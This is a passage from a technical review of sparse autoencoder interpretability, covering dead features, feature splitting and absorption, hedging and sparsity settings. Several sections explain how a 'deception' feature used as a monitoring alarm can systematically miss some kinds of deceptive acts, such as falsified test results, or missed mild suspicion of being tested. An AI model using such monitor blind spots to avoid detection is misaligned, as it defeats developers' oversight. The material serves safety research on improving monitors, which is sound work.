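| Simon and colleagues | Silent for 100,000 held-out examples | 1 in 140,000 |
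| Delisle and Tan | Fires on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A feature that perfectly detects a concept appearing on average once in ten million tokens has a 37% chance of counting as dead over a window of 10 million tokens, and a 99% chance over 100,000. Windows measured in training steps are even harder to compare, because their length in activations depends on the batch size. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses 1,000 steps for one model, which would be 4 million activations at a batch size of 4,096 but 131 million at the batch size OpenAI used.

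A feature that rarely fires may still be a good one. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for a raised hemidiaphragm (half of the breathing muscle) that fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples. It was among the most interpretable features in its dictionary, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.97. A cut-off that removes features firing on fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples would have discarded it.

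Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the opposite case. When they set L0 to 15, many features in their BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries counted as dead because they fired too rarely to register within the window. The rarest concept in their data appears in roughly 1 of 2,000 samples, so these features can't have been accurate detectors of any concept. The researchers suspect training settled on a poor solution. To tell whether a rare feature resembles these or the radiology feature, one has to examine the inputs on which it fires.

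The choice of window makes little difference for many SAEs. Simon and colleagues found that the dead-feature rate levelled off within about 100,000 examples across the kinds of model they checked. But their dictionaries usually had 8,192 features, and the window probably matters more for a much wider dictionary meant to include rare concepts.

### How to revive a dead feature

Resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, replaces the weights of dead features without changing the gradient rule. At intervals during training, it points each dead feature toward a direction the SAE reconstructs badly. If the feature then fires, it receives ordinary gradients again. Gao and colleagues resampled their ReLU baselines four times, and the baselines ended up with about as few dead features as the TopK SAEs, or fewer.

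Ghost gradients, which Anthropic researchers proposed in early 2024, keep a dead feature's weights and supply a gradient to train them. The dead features produce a separate reconstruction, and the gradient of its error updates their weights, although they still contribute nothing to the SAE's output.

Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss, AuxK, works in a similar way and is now common. It takes the dead features with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and decodes them into a vector ê. The full loss becomes

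‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. The dead features thus learn to predict what the live ones missed. In the toy example with only d₃ active, their target would be (−0.32, 0.24). The extra term adds about 10% to the cost of training.

Implementations such as the one in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) treat e as a fixed target, so the extra gradient can't reach the live features through it. The gradient changes only the weights of the selected dead features and a bias that all features share, though changing that bias can still shift every feature's later scores. At most 3 of the 16,384 features in any of these SAEs were dead at the recorded checkpoints.

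AuxK can make a very large difference. In *Explanations that Transfer*, it cut the average number of dead features at k = 64 from 2,713 to 38. But it has three weaknesses:

- It usually applies a ReLU to the dead features' scores, so a feature whose score is negative on every input still gets no gradient.
- In a Matryoshka SAE, it trains a dead feature from the smallest dictionary on the small error left by the full one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead gave each nested dictionary its own target, which reduced the number of dead features but did not eliminate them.
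- It can't distinguish a dead feature from a rare one. A good detector of a very rare concept may stay silent for the whole window, and AuxK could then pull it toward unrelated errors.

### A constant offset can kill features before training starts

Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on many models and got almost no dead features for GPT-2 but 72% for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. They traced the difference to entries of the activation vector that are large and nearly the same on every input. Let μ be the average activation. At the start of training the biases are zero, and feature i's score is

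w_i · x = w_i · μ + w_i · (x − μ)

The w_i · μ term is the same for every input. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature with a weight of +0.01 on that entry gets +10 from it on every input and always fires, while a feature with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires.

The severity of the offset is γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry. For random starting weights and N test examples, the expected share of features whose scores are always negative is

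Φ(−C/γ), with C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100,000 examples, C is about 4.26. The share is then 1 in 100,000 at γ = 1, 30% at γ = 8 and 42% at γ = 20, and it approaches 50% as γ grows. Counting over 10 million examples would lower the figure at γ = 8 only to 26%, so a longer window rescues few of these features. TopK competition kills many more. With k = 64 and 8,192 features, the total approaches 99.2%, because the same 64 features win every time.

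Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the initial share of features that died through negative scores and 0.89 with the share that died through competition. The formula assumes roughly normal variation. It overpredicts deaths where activations have more extreme values, because an extreme input sometimes activates a feature that the formula counts as dead.

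Some dead features recover during training. On synthetic data with γ = 20, the features that had lost the competition recovered within about 200,000 steps, as the winning features' scores fell. Features with negative scores recovered much more slowly because their recovery depended on the shared bias learning μ, and they stayed dead when the researchers froze the bias. At γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of all features were still dead after 2 million steps. AuxK helped mainly by keeping more features' scores from falling below zero while the others recovered. It did not make the bias learn faster.

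Setting the bias to the centre of the activations before training removes the constant term. In a middle layer of ESM3, a protein model, about 75% of features were dead after ordinary training, compared with 25% with AuxK and almost none with centring. A centred dictionary of 2,048 features also had good detectors for more biological concepts (100 of 187) than an uncentred dictionary of 8,192 features (73).

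Centring does not prevent dead features when the activations vary in too few directions. In Evo1, a genome model, 4 of 4,096 directions account for 99% of the variance, and about 58% of features were still dead after training on centred activations. Rescaling the activations so that every direction has equal variance reduced the share of dead features at initialisation to zero.

### Long activations crowd out other features

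Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried, but these were fairly small models such as GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) found very high rates of dead features on larger language models when they turned AuxK off. They had already initialised the bias at the centre of the activations, so a constant offset is probably not the main cause.

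One proposed cause of dead features is the length of the activation vectors. A dot-product score equals the length of the activation times the length of the encoder row times the cosine of the angle between them. If two encoder rows have length one, a feature with a cosine of 0.2 on an activation of length 100 scores 20, while one with a cosine of 0.9 on an activation of length 10 scores 9. BatchTopK compares both scores in the same ranking, so the poorly aligned feature comes first. Features that respond to direction then seldom fire and learn little. Activation length has little effect on the language model itself, which rescales activations before each layer processes them.

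Naihin and Stambler replaced the dot product with a score based on the cosine, in which each feature learns how much weight to give to length. They then compared death rates after training on 50 million tokens without AuxK:

| Model and layer | Dead, dot product | Dead, cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, layer 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% |
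| Gemma-2-2B, three layers | 54–69% | 0.0–0.1% |

The remaining 72.4% at layer 18 suggests that length is only part of the problem there. The researchers describe these runs as a stress test because the major public recipes use AuxK or an equivalent.

Massive activations cause a related problem. In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector become enormous at certain positions, often the first token. Delisle and Tan found that up to 99.9% of the variance can lie along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). One or two features could represent that direction, but each TopK SAE used between 38 and 106 features that pointed partly along PC1 and whose other components cancelled out. In three models, including Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features on tokens with massive activations were at least slightly aligned with PC1.

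When the researchers removed PC1 before training and added it back to the output, the number of live features in Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 5,098 to 7,638 out of 14,336. These counts use the strict cut-off of about 1 in 1,000, so many of the features not counted as live probably fire occasionally. In GPT-2, where nearly all features were already alive, the change was small.

The features that share PC1 are alive, and they look important because removing one upsets the cancellation and damages the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in an SAE trained from different starting weights, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Excluding features aligned with PC1 from the ranking mostly fixed this without retraining, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 had a counterpart across the models tested. Adding an L1 penalty also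 worked, because it penalizes total activation, which is larger for several partly aligned features than for one that points straight along PC1.

PC1 also inflates explained variance. If PC1 holds 99% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, an SAE that explains 99.8% of the total still misses a fifth of the variance outside PC1. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

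### What a dead-feature rate can show

A high rate of dead features means that much of the dictionary is wasted. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, 65% of the 34 million features were dead. That leaves an auditor 12 million to search, and the dictionary has less room for rare concepts than its width suggests. A high rate also suggests a fault in training, such as an offset in the activations or too few features active at a time. But it doesn't discredit the features that survive. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which passed several careful checks, comes from this same dictionary.

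A low rate of dead features is much weaker evidence, because a feature can fire regularly without representing anything useful. Even SAEs with half their weights frozen at random values had at most 1% dead features in Korznikov and colleagues' tests. With AuxK on, Naihin and Stambler found almost no dead features in either of their main dictionaries for Qwen3-8B, and both dictionaries explained about 77% of the variance. Yet the best single feature for a labelled concept was right only 67% of the time with the dot-product score and 81% with the cosine score.

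To find out why, they looked for features that fired on the same tokens and pointed in similar directions in both dictionaries. Only 13.4% of the live dot-product features had such a counterpart, and they conclude that most of the rest detect vector length. The low match rate alone doesn't establish this, since separately trained dictionaries often share few features. The activations of the unmatched features are better evidence, because 86% of them fell on the longest quarter of the vectors, compared with the 25% expected for a feature unrelated to length. But a language model judged about a fifth of the features in both dictionaries interpretable, so some of the unmatched ones may carry information that the labelled concepts don't cover.

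Features that AuxK has revived need separate checks. AuxK trains them on the error left by other features, and that error may combine several concepts or be mostly noise. A feature that revives nine-tenths of the way through training also has little time to learn from the main loss, and a label from an earlier checkpoint may no longer fit it. Naihin and Stambler did not test revived features separately, so their averages can't show whether revived features are worse than the rest. A developer could record when each feature last counted as dead, then check whether late revivals have more false positives, more misses or less agreement between training runs than features that never died. If a "deception" feature turned out to be a late revival, its own error rates would matter more than the dictionary's average.

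## Dictionary width: splitting, absorption and rare concepts

The main reason to train a wide dictionary is to cover rare concepts. But a wider dictionary often splits a broad feature into several narrow ones, and a broad feature that survives can fail to activate on some examples of its concept. An auditor might find one clean "deception" feature in a narrow dictionary, but find only a set of narrow features in a wider one, or a general feature that doesn't activate on some kinds of deception.

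### Why a broad feature splits

Suppose a language model represents mathematics, algebra and geometry with orthogonal unit vectors m, a and g. Algebra texts produce the activation m + a, geometry texts produce m + g, and the two kinds of text are equally common. The table shows the best an SAE can do with one, two or three features for this topic, ignoring shrinkage.

| Features | Active per text | Squared error | Sum of activations |
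|---|---|---|---|
| "Mathematics" only | 1 | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| "Algebra" and "geometry" | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| "Mathematics", "algebra" and "geometry" | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With one feature, the SAE's best direction is m plus half of a and half of g, and the feature fires on all mathematics. With two, the SAE can use the directions m + a and m + g and reconstruct every text exactly with one active feature. Both directions contain m, but neither feature represents mathematics in general. With three, the SAE could give each concept its own feature, but each text would then require two active features. This would raise the L1 penalty without reducing the error, so training favours the split.

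Features split in a similar way in real dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their dictionary of 1 million features, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the largest. One dictionary in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for Gemma-2 models, has separate features for words starting with a capital "L" and a lowercase "l".

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024), which describes the "L" case, doesn't treat such splits as a problem in themselves, because the pieces are easy to find. Its method trains a classifier on the best single feature for a concept, then on the best two, and so on. An extra feature counts as another piece if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. For "L", the second feature added about 0.08 and each later one less than 0.01. A monitor for a split concept has to include all the pieces.

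### Absorption leaves gaps in a general feature

In absorption, the general feature still exists but no longer fires on some of its cases. Chanin and colleagues studied it using the first letters of words, because the correct answer is always known. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few solved examples ("tartan has the first letter: T") followed by a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activation at that word, then looked for the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

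In one Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although a probe for the same property classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Another feature, 1085, fired on "short" in its various forms. Its direction was about a fifth as aligned with the probe's as feature 6510's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

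To check that the model used this contribution, the researchers set feature 1085 to zero. The model's preference for S over other letters fell far more than when they zeroed any other feature. Zeroing only the part of feature 1085 that remained after removing its S component had no significant effect. So the "short" feature carried the information that the word starts with S.

They count a word as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly, no feature for that letter activates, and zeroing one other feature aligned with the probe has by far the largest effect. The absorption rate is the fraction of correctly classified words that are absorbed. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues measured a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40.

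The absorption rate is probably too low, because it excludes words where several features share the absorbed direction or the general feature still fires weakly. The metric also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer.

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", so that "short" produces s + w and other S words produce s. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1:

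S feature: activation = (amount of s) − δ × (amount of w), direction = s

"short" feature: activation = (amount of w), direction = w + δs

On "short", the S feature has activation 1 − δ and the other has activation 1. Together they give (1 − δ)s + w + δs = s + w, which is exact for every δ. The average sum of activations is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of tokens that are "short" and p₁₀ the share that are other S words. Raising δ lowers the penalty without adding any error, so full absorption is best. The proof lets the length of the "short" direction grow with δ. If training fixes that length at one, the sum on "short" falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of 1, and absorption still pays. The saving is proportional to p₁₁, so the pressure is strongest for the most common special cases.

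TopK designs have no such penalty, but absorption frees one of the k places for a feature that can reduce the error elsewhere. The researchers saw the same pattern in a toy experiment with BatchTopK.

In other toy experiments, absorption was only partial. When the strength of the general concept varied a little, its feature activated at 1.00 if the concept appeared alone and at 0.22 if the special case was also present. With both present, the feature switched off if the general concept was weaker than usual, at 0.75. Absorption was milder when the special case sometimes appeared without the general concept. If 5% of the special case's appearances were alone, the general feature activated at 0.67 when both were present.

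### What a gap does to a "deception" alarm

Suppose a developer uses a general "deception" feature as an alarm, but a feature for falsified test results has absorbed it in those cases. In an invented sample of 1,000 deceptive acts, 300 involve falsified results. The general feature fires on none of those 300 and on 95% of the other 700, so it catches 665 of the 1,000. If the developer's test set contains no falsified results, the alarm will still appear to catch 95% of deceptive acts.

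The alarm misses about a third of deceptive acts, and absorption makes these misses worse than random ones. If each act had an independent 33.5% chance of going unnoticed, a model that deceived ten times would have about a 1 in 56,000 chance of avoiding detection. With absorption, a model that falsifies results ten times is never detected. Partial absorption can have the same effect if the activation falls below the alarm's threshold, as the toy experiment's activation of 0.22 would with a threshold of 0.5.

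The falsified-results feature does fire, so a developer who knows about it can add it to the alarm. To find such features, Chanin and colleagues suggest taking the dot product of each active feature's contribution to the reconstruction with the direction of a probe for the general concept. Features with a large dot product carry part of that concept, whatever their labels. But adding up all these dot products amounts to running the probe on the reconstruction, and a developer with a good probe could run it directly on the activation.

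First letters are an especially clear hierarchy, because "short" always starts with S. Falsifying results to mislead someone is likewise always deception, but a model may not represent all deception with one shared direction. The size of the gap in a deception feature therefore has to be measured on labelled examples of each kind of deception. Absorption also requires the dictionary to have a feature for the specific kind of deception, and whether it does depends on how common that kind is in the training text.

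### How common a concept must be to get a feature

Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency affects its chance of getting a feature. They chose 100–200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase naming each concept and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude described each feature, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept.

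In all three dictionaries, a concept had even odds of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With the dead-feature rates above, that gives roughly these thresholds:

| Width | Live features | Frequency for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

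By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. Dead features raise the threshold under the same rule. If all 34 million features had been alive and the rule still held, the threshold would have been about 1 in 34 million.

The rule is a rough guide because it gives only even odds and is based on one language model and concepts with one-word names. Some counts are also too high because a word can have several meanings. For example, a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. The word count could be much more misleading for something like deception. Novels and news reports often discuss lying, so even a narrow dictionary should have a feature for deception as a topic. A model's own intention to deceive its user may be far rarer in the training text, and a feature for it would then need a much wider dictionary.

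Making a rare concept more common in the SAE's training text could take less compute than adding width. But Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's training data or in Claude's mattered, because the two datasets were very similar. If the model represents a concept weakly because it rarely saw it, showing the SAE more examples may help less. Anthropic's later experiment with synthetic bioweapons texts suggests that the SAE's own data matters at least to some extent.

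### Is there a correct width?

Bricken and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a wide enough SAE might find a model's "true features". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no SAE does, however wide. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of the features breaks down into simpler ones).

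A method called stitching tests completeness by adding features from a wider dictionary to a narrower one, one at a time. If the reconstruction error falls, the feature carries information the narrower dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the narrower dictionary already had that information and now counts it twice. In a comparison of GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 features in the wider dictionary (43%) had no close match in the narrower one, where a close match means a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Most of these lowered the error when added. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the narrower dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3.

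To test whether SAE features can be broken into smaller ones, researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It split the "Einstein" feature into science, famous people, Germany, words starting with a capital E and a few others. Given only descriptions of such pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of about the same width as the meta-SAE, which suggests that many features in wide dictionaries are combinations of features from narrow ones.

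Training for sparsity can favour features that combine concepts, even when the concepts are independent. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary can use six features, two of which are active on a blue square, or nine features, one for each combination, with only one active.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the "Einstein" feature may also have a component of its own that the pieces don't capture. The meta-SAE's results also depend on its own width and sparsity, so its pieces may be no more fundamental than the features it breaks down.

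Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about width. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M "atoms", and that the atoms are distinct enough to tell apart. They prove that, if enough combinations of atoms occur, any other dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly needs at least as many active features as the dictionary of atoms. If the other dictionary has fewer than M features in total, it must use at least 2K of them on some inputs.

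A second theorem covers dictionaries with only m features, fewer than there are atoms. If the dictionary has K active features and close to the lowest possible error, it recovers every atom whose frequency p_i satisfies

p_i ≥ C × (p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_M)

where the atoms run from most to least common and C is a constant. Widening the dictionary shrinks the sum on the right, so the SAE recovers more of the list, starting with the most common atoms. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of the rank, it covers a number of atoms proportional to √m, or about 360 for 131,072 features if the constant factor is 1. In their simulations, SAEs recovered far more.

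They tested the theory with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match (cosine of at least 0.7) in all five wider dictionaries. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26–59% of their directions.

The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is wide enough. They found this with the feature for words starting with "a" in one of the embedding models. The table shows how often it fired on words with four longer prefixes:

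| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" often fired in place of the general feature. At 131,072, those separate features were still present, but the general feature fired alongside them.

The two theories rest on different assumptions, which is why this seems to conflict with the proof that absorption lowers the loss. In the proof, every concept has a strength of exactly 1. Peng and colleagues let a specific concept be stronger than the general one. Suppose s has strength 0.5 and w has strength 1. Under full absorption, the "short" feature adds a full unit of s, and the S feature can't subtract the excess because its activation can't go below zero, so absorption adds error. Their theory also has no L1 penalty,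 only a limit on the number of active features.

That limit may explain much of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues used k = 32 for dictionaries of up to 4,096 features and 128 for the two widest. When they gave the narrower dictionaries the same k as the widest, the dip in the "a" feature disappeared, which suggests having too few active features caused it. In Leask and colleagues' experiments, L0 stayed between 42 and 44 as the GPT-2 dictionaries grew from 3,072 to 98,304 features. Their wide dictionaries may contain so many combined features because so few features could be active on each token. Neither group's results show what would happen in GPT-2 with a higher L0.

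The optimistic result has limits for safety work. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the residual stream, where most safety work uses SAEs, and their widest dictionary is 256 times narrower than Anthropic's largest. They attribute the related San Francisco features in Anthropic's dictionary to an L1 penalty that was too high, but nobody knows the true K, so the same explanation would fit any split at any width. Retraining that dictionary with a weaker penalty would test their explanation, because a general San Francisco feature should come back if they are right.

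Rare concepts are the hardest to check. Common features were more likely to persist across widths, and a concept that first appears in the widest dictionary can't be checked against a wider one. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. For an alarm that relies on a general feature, a developer could compare how many labelled cases the feature catches at each width. A sharp drop would suggest splitting or absorption.

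### Extra width can go to shapes instead of concepts

Both sides of this dispute mostly treat a concept as a single direction, but some concepts seem to need more than one dimension. In GPT-2, for example, the activations for the days of the week form a cycle. Michaud and colleagues call such shapes feature manifolds and ask how many features an SAE would use to represent them.

In the first experiment, SAEs were trained on points on a circle. When an SAE had four features, each fired on a wide arc. Increasing the number to 24 shortened the arcs and slightly lowered the loss, but the extra features only cut the same concept into smaller pieces.

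Their theory compares two rates. The frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a concept with n features falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the loss on each shape soon levels off, and the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the width N. If β is smaller, common shapes keep taking features, and the number of concepts grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only 5.4 times as many concepts. In a simulation where a single very common concept was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts, and almost all the remaining features covered that manifold.

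Whether this happens in language models is unresolved. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at 0.5–0.7 from how quickly firing rates fall with rank in Gemma Scope dictionaries. But in their formula the slope equals −(1+α), so the slopes they report, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative, which is outside the range the theory covers.

Their evidence on β is more reassuring. On hollow spheres of 6–8 dimensions, β was only about 0.05. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a concept varied in strength, the loss levelled off after about two features per dimension. If many features covered the same small shape, they would have near-identical neighbours, but few features in a layer of Gemma-2-2B had one. In one dictionary, 10–100 features had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but those neighbours were dead.

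Even a modest amount of this could cause an alarm to miss cases. If a model's suspicion that it was being tested lay along a curve from mild doubt to certainty, each feature might fire on only part of the curve. An alarm built on the feature for certainty would then miss mild doubt.

### What Matryoshka training changes and costs

Matryoshka SAEs penalize absorption because each of their nested dictionaries must reconstruct the activation on its own. In the earlier example, suppose the S feature belongs to the smallest dictionary and the "short" feature only to a larger one. On the word "short", the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 2 if the S feature is silent and 1 if it fires. Absorption still uses one fewer active feature in the full dictionary, but it adds error in the smallest one.

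Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. At an L0 of 40, they compared one with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE of the same width:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer, and automated interpretability scores were similar. On almost all measures, the Matryoshka design's scores stayed level or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while those of other designs often fell. It did especially well at removing spurious correlations and on targeted probe perturbation, but Chanin later recommended dropping both tests.

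Nesting protects a general feature from absorption only if the feature belongs to a smaller dictionary than its special cases. The smallest dictionaries tend to learn features that reduce error across all text, so a general but rare concept such as deception may end up among the last 34,816 features, together with its special cases. The nested loss would then not discourage absorption between them. The small inner dictionaries also make feature hedging more likely, in which one feature mixes several correlated concepts, as the single "mathematics" feature did with algebra and geometry. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that useful features recur in another training run or at another sparsity.

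Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs may need less of this built-in hierarchy if they are wide enough and have enough active features. Their broadest "a" feature came from a plain TopK SAE with k = 128 and fired on at least 93% of words with each of the four prefixes.

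## How many features should be active at once

An SAE's L0 is the average number of features active on a token. If a language model builds an activation by adding up the directions of the concepts present, then choosing an L0 means guessing how many concepts are present on an average token, which nobody knows for any language model. Most papers instead treat L0 as a free choice that trades better reconstruction for activations that are easier to read as fewer features are active.

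The right number of active features probably also differs between tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, estimated the number of independent directions in which two language models' activations vary at each position, and found that it rises steadily through a text. Standard SAE training applies the same sparsity pressure at every position. Two newer designs let the number of active features vary. *AdaptiveK* (2025) sets k from an estimate of how complex the context is, and Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, train a small network to choose k for each input. The rule that turns complexity into k still determines the average L0, so these designs don't settle what L0 should be.

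### How one feature comes to mix two concepts

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies SAEs that have room for only one of two related concepts. Training mixes part of the second concept into a feature that should ideally represent only the first, because this lowers the reconstruction error.

Suppose deception appears in 25% of texts, and money appears in 60% of the deceptive texts but 20% of the others (all invented figures). Deception adds a unit vector d to the activation, and money adds a unit vector m at right angles to d. The SAE has a single feature, which fires with strength 1 when deception is present.

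Money appears in 30% of texts overall. If the feature's direction is exactly d, the best the decoder can do about money is to add 0.3m to every reconstruction through its offset. The average squared error is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The decoder does better if it uses the feature as a clue about money. The offset then supplies 0.2m, and the feature's direction becomes

d + (0.6 − 0.2)m = d + 0.4m

The reconstruction now contains 0.6m on deceptive texts and 0.2m on the rest, and the error falls to 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.18. The amount mixed in is the difference between how often the second concept appears with the first and how often it appears without it. This difference is zero for independent concepts, and it would be negative if money were rarer in deceptive texts than in the rest.

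The one-feature SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained showed the same pattern, and their encoders also mixed the concepts. If the encoder in this example used the mixed direction, scaled to length one, the feature would score 0.93 on deception alone, 1.30 on both concepts and 0.37 on money alone, so an alarm with a threshold of 0.3 would go off on honest invoices. A strong L1 penalty kept positively correlated concepts from mixing, because a mixed feature fires more often. The penalty didn't help when the second concept appeared only together with the first, or when the correlation was negative.

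To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training both it and an unmodified copy. If an old feature had included part of a concept that lacked its own feature, it should lose that part once the concept has one. So they measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, and subtracted the same measurement for random directions. In a separate run, they added one feature, which responded to stylesheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most responded to "rel", an attribute used to link stylesheets.

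In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. In Matryoshka SAEs, giving each nested dictionary's loss about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one's improved sparse probing scores. L0 had only a minor effect on hedging, which increased at very low L0 in BatchTopK SAEs. But the test adds features to a BatchTopK SAE without increasing how many can be active, so it may miss hedging caused by a low L0.

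### What happens when L0 is too low

A dictionary wide enough to give every concept its own feature can still hedge if too few features can be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this with synthetic activations built from known, orthogonal directions. In the smallest case, there were five concepts, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. The first concept tended to appear with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE started from the correct dictionary but had an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary. The features for the other four concepts each took on part of the first concept's direction.

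A larger case had 50 concepts, with 11 present on average. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. The researchers also built an SAE from the correct directions, and with the same limit of five active features, its error was 4.88. When L0 is too low, training for low error therefore moves the SAE away from the correct dictionary.

This undermines the common practice of comparing SAEs by plotting explained variance against L0 and preferring the design with the higher curve. In this toy case, the correct dictionary explained less variance than the trained SAEs at every L0 below 11. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much, although their features barely resembled the true concepts.

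At an L0 of 5, every feature was mixed, whereas at 18 some were mixed but many stayed correct. SAEs that started at an L0 of 2 and rose to 11 during training never fully recovered, while those that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the right features. This is a reason to start high when the right L0 is unknown.

### Looking for a better L0

With a real model there is no list of true concepts to compare against, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for a symptom of mixing. Most concepts are absent from any one token, so a clean feature's direction should have a dot product near zero with most activations. A feature that mixes many concepts overlaps with activations that contain any of them. For B activations and a dictionary of h features, the score is

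s_n = the (n × B)-th largest of the B × h dot products d_i · (x − b_dec)

with n set to about half of h. At that rank, nearly all the features concerned should be inactive, so a large s_n suggests mixing. The procedure is to train SAEs at several values of L0 and see where s_n is lowest. On the synthetic data with 11 active concepts, it was lowest at 11. The average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions worked about as well.

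They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, s_n rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks peaked near the same L0. Most public SAEs with a reported L0 on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, have an L0 below 100. If the result holds more widely, many of the features researchers now study are mixtures.

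The score is better at detecting when L0 is too low than when it is too high. In one Gemma layer, the score stayed nearly flat above an L0 of 200. In another, the dot products clustered more tightly around zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but a second group appeared well above zero. The researchers suspect that 750 was too high for some features and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs degraded less at high L0, possibly because each feature has its own threshold.

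An L0 of 200 also does not carry over to other dictionaries, because the best L0 depends on the dictionary's width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's later synthetic benchmark has 16,384 concepts, with 34 active on average. An L0 of 25 worked well there for most SAE designs with 4,096 features, presumably because a dictionary of that size covers only some of the active concepts.

### More active features, less stable rare ones

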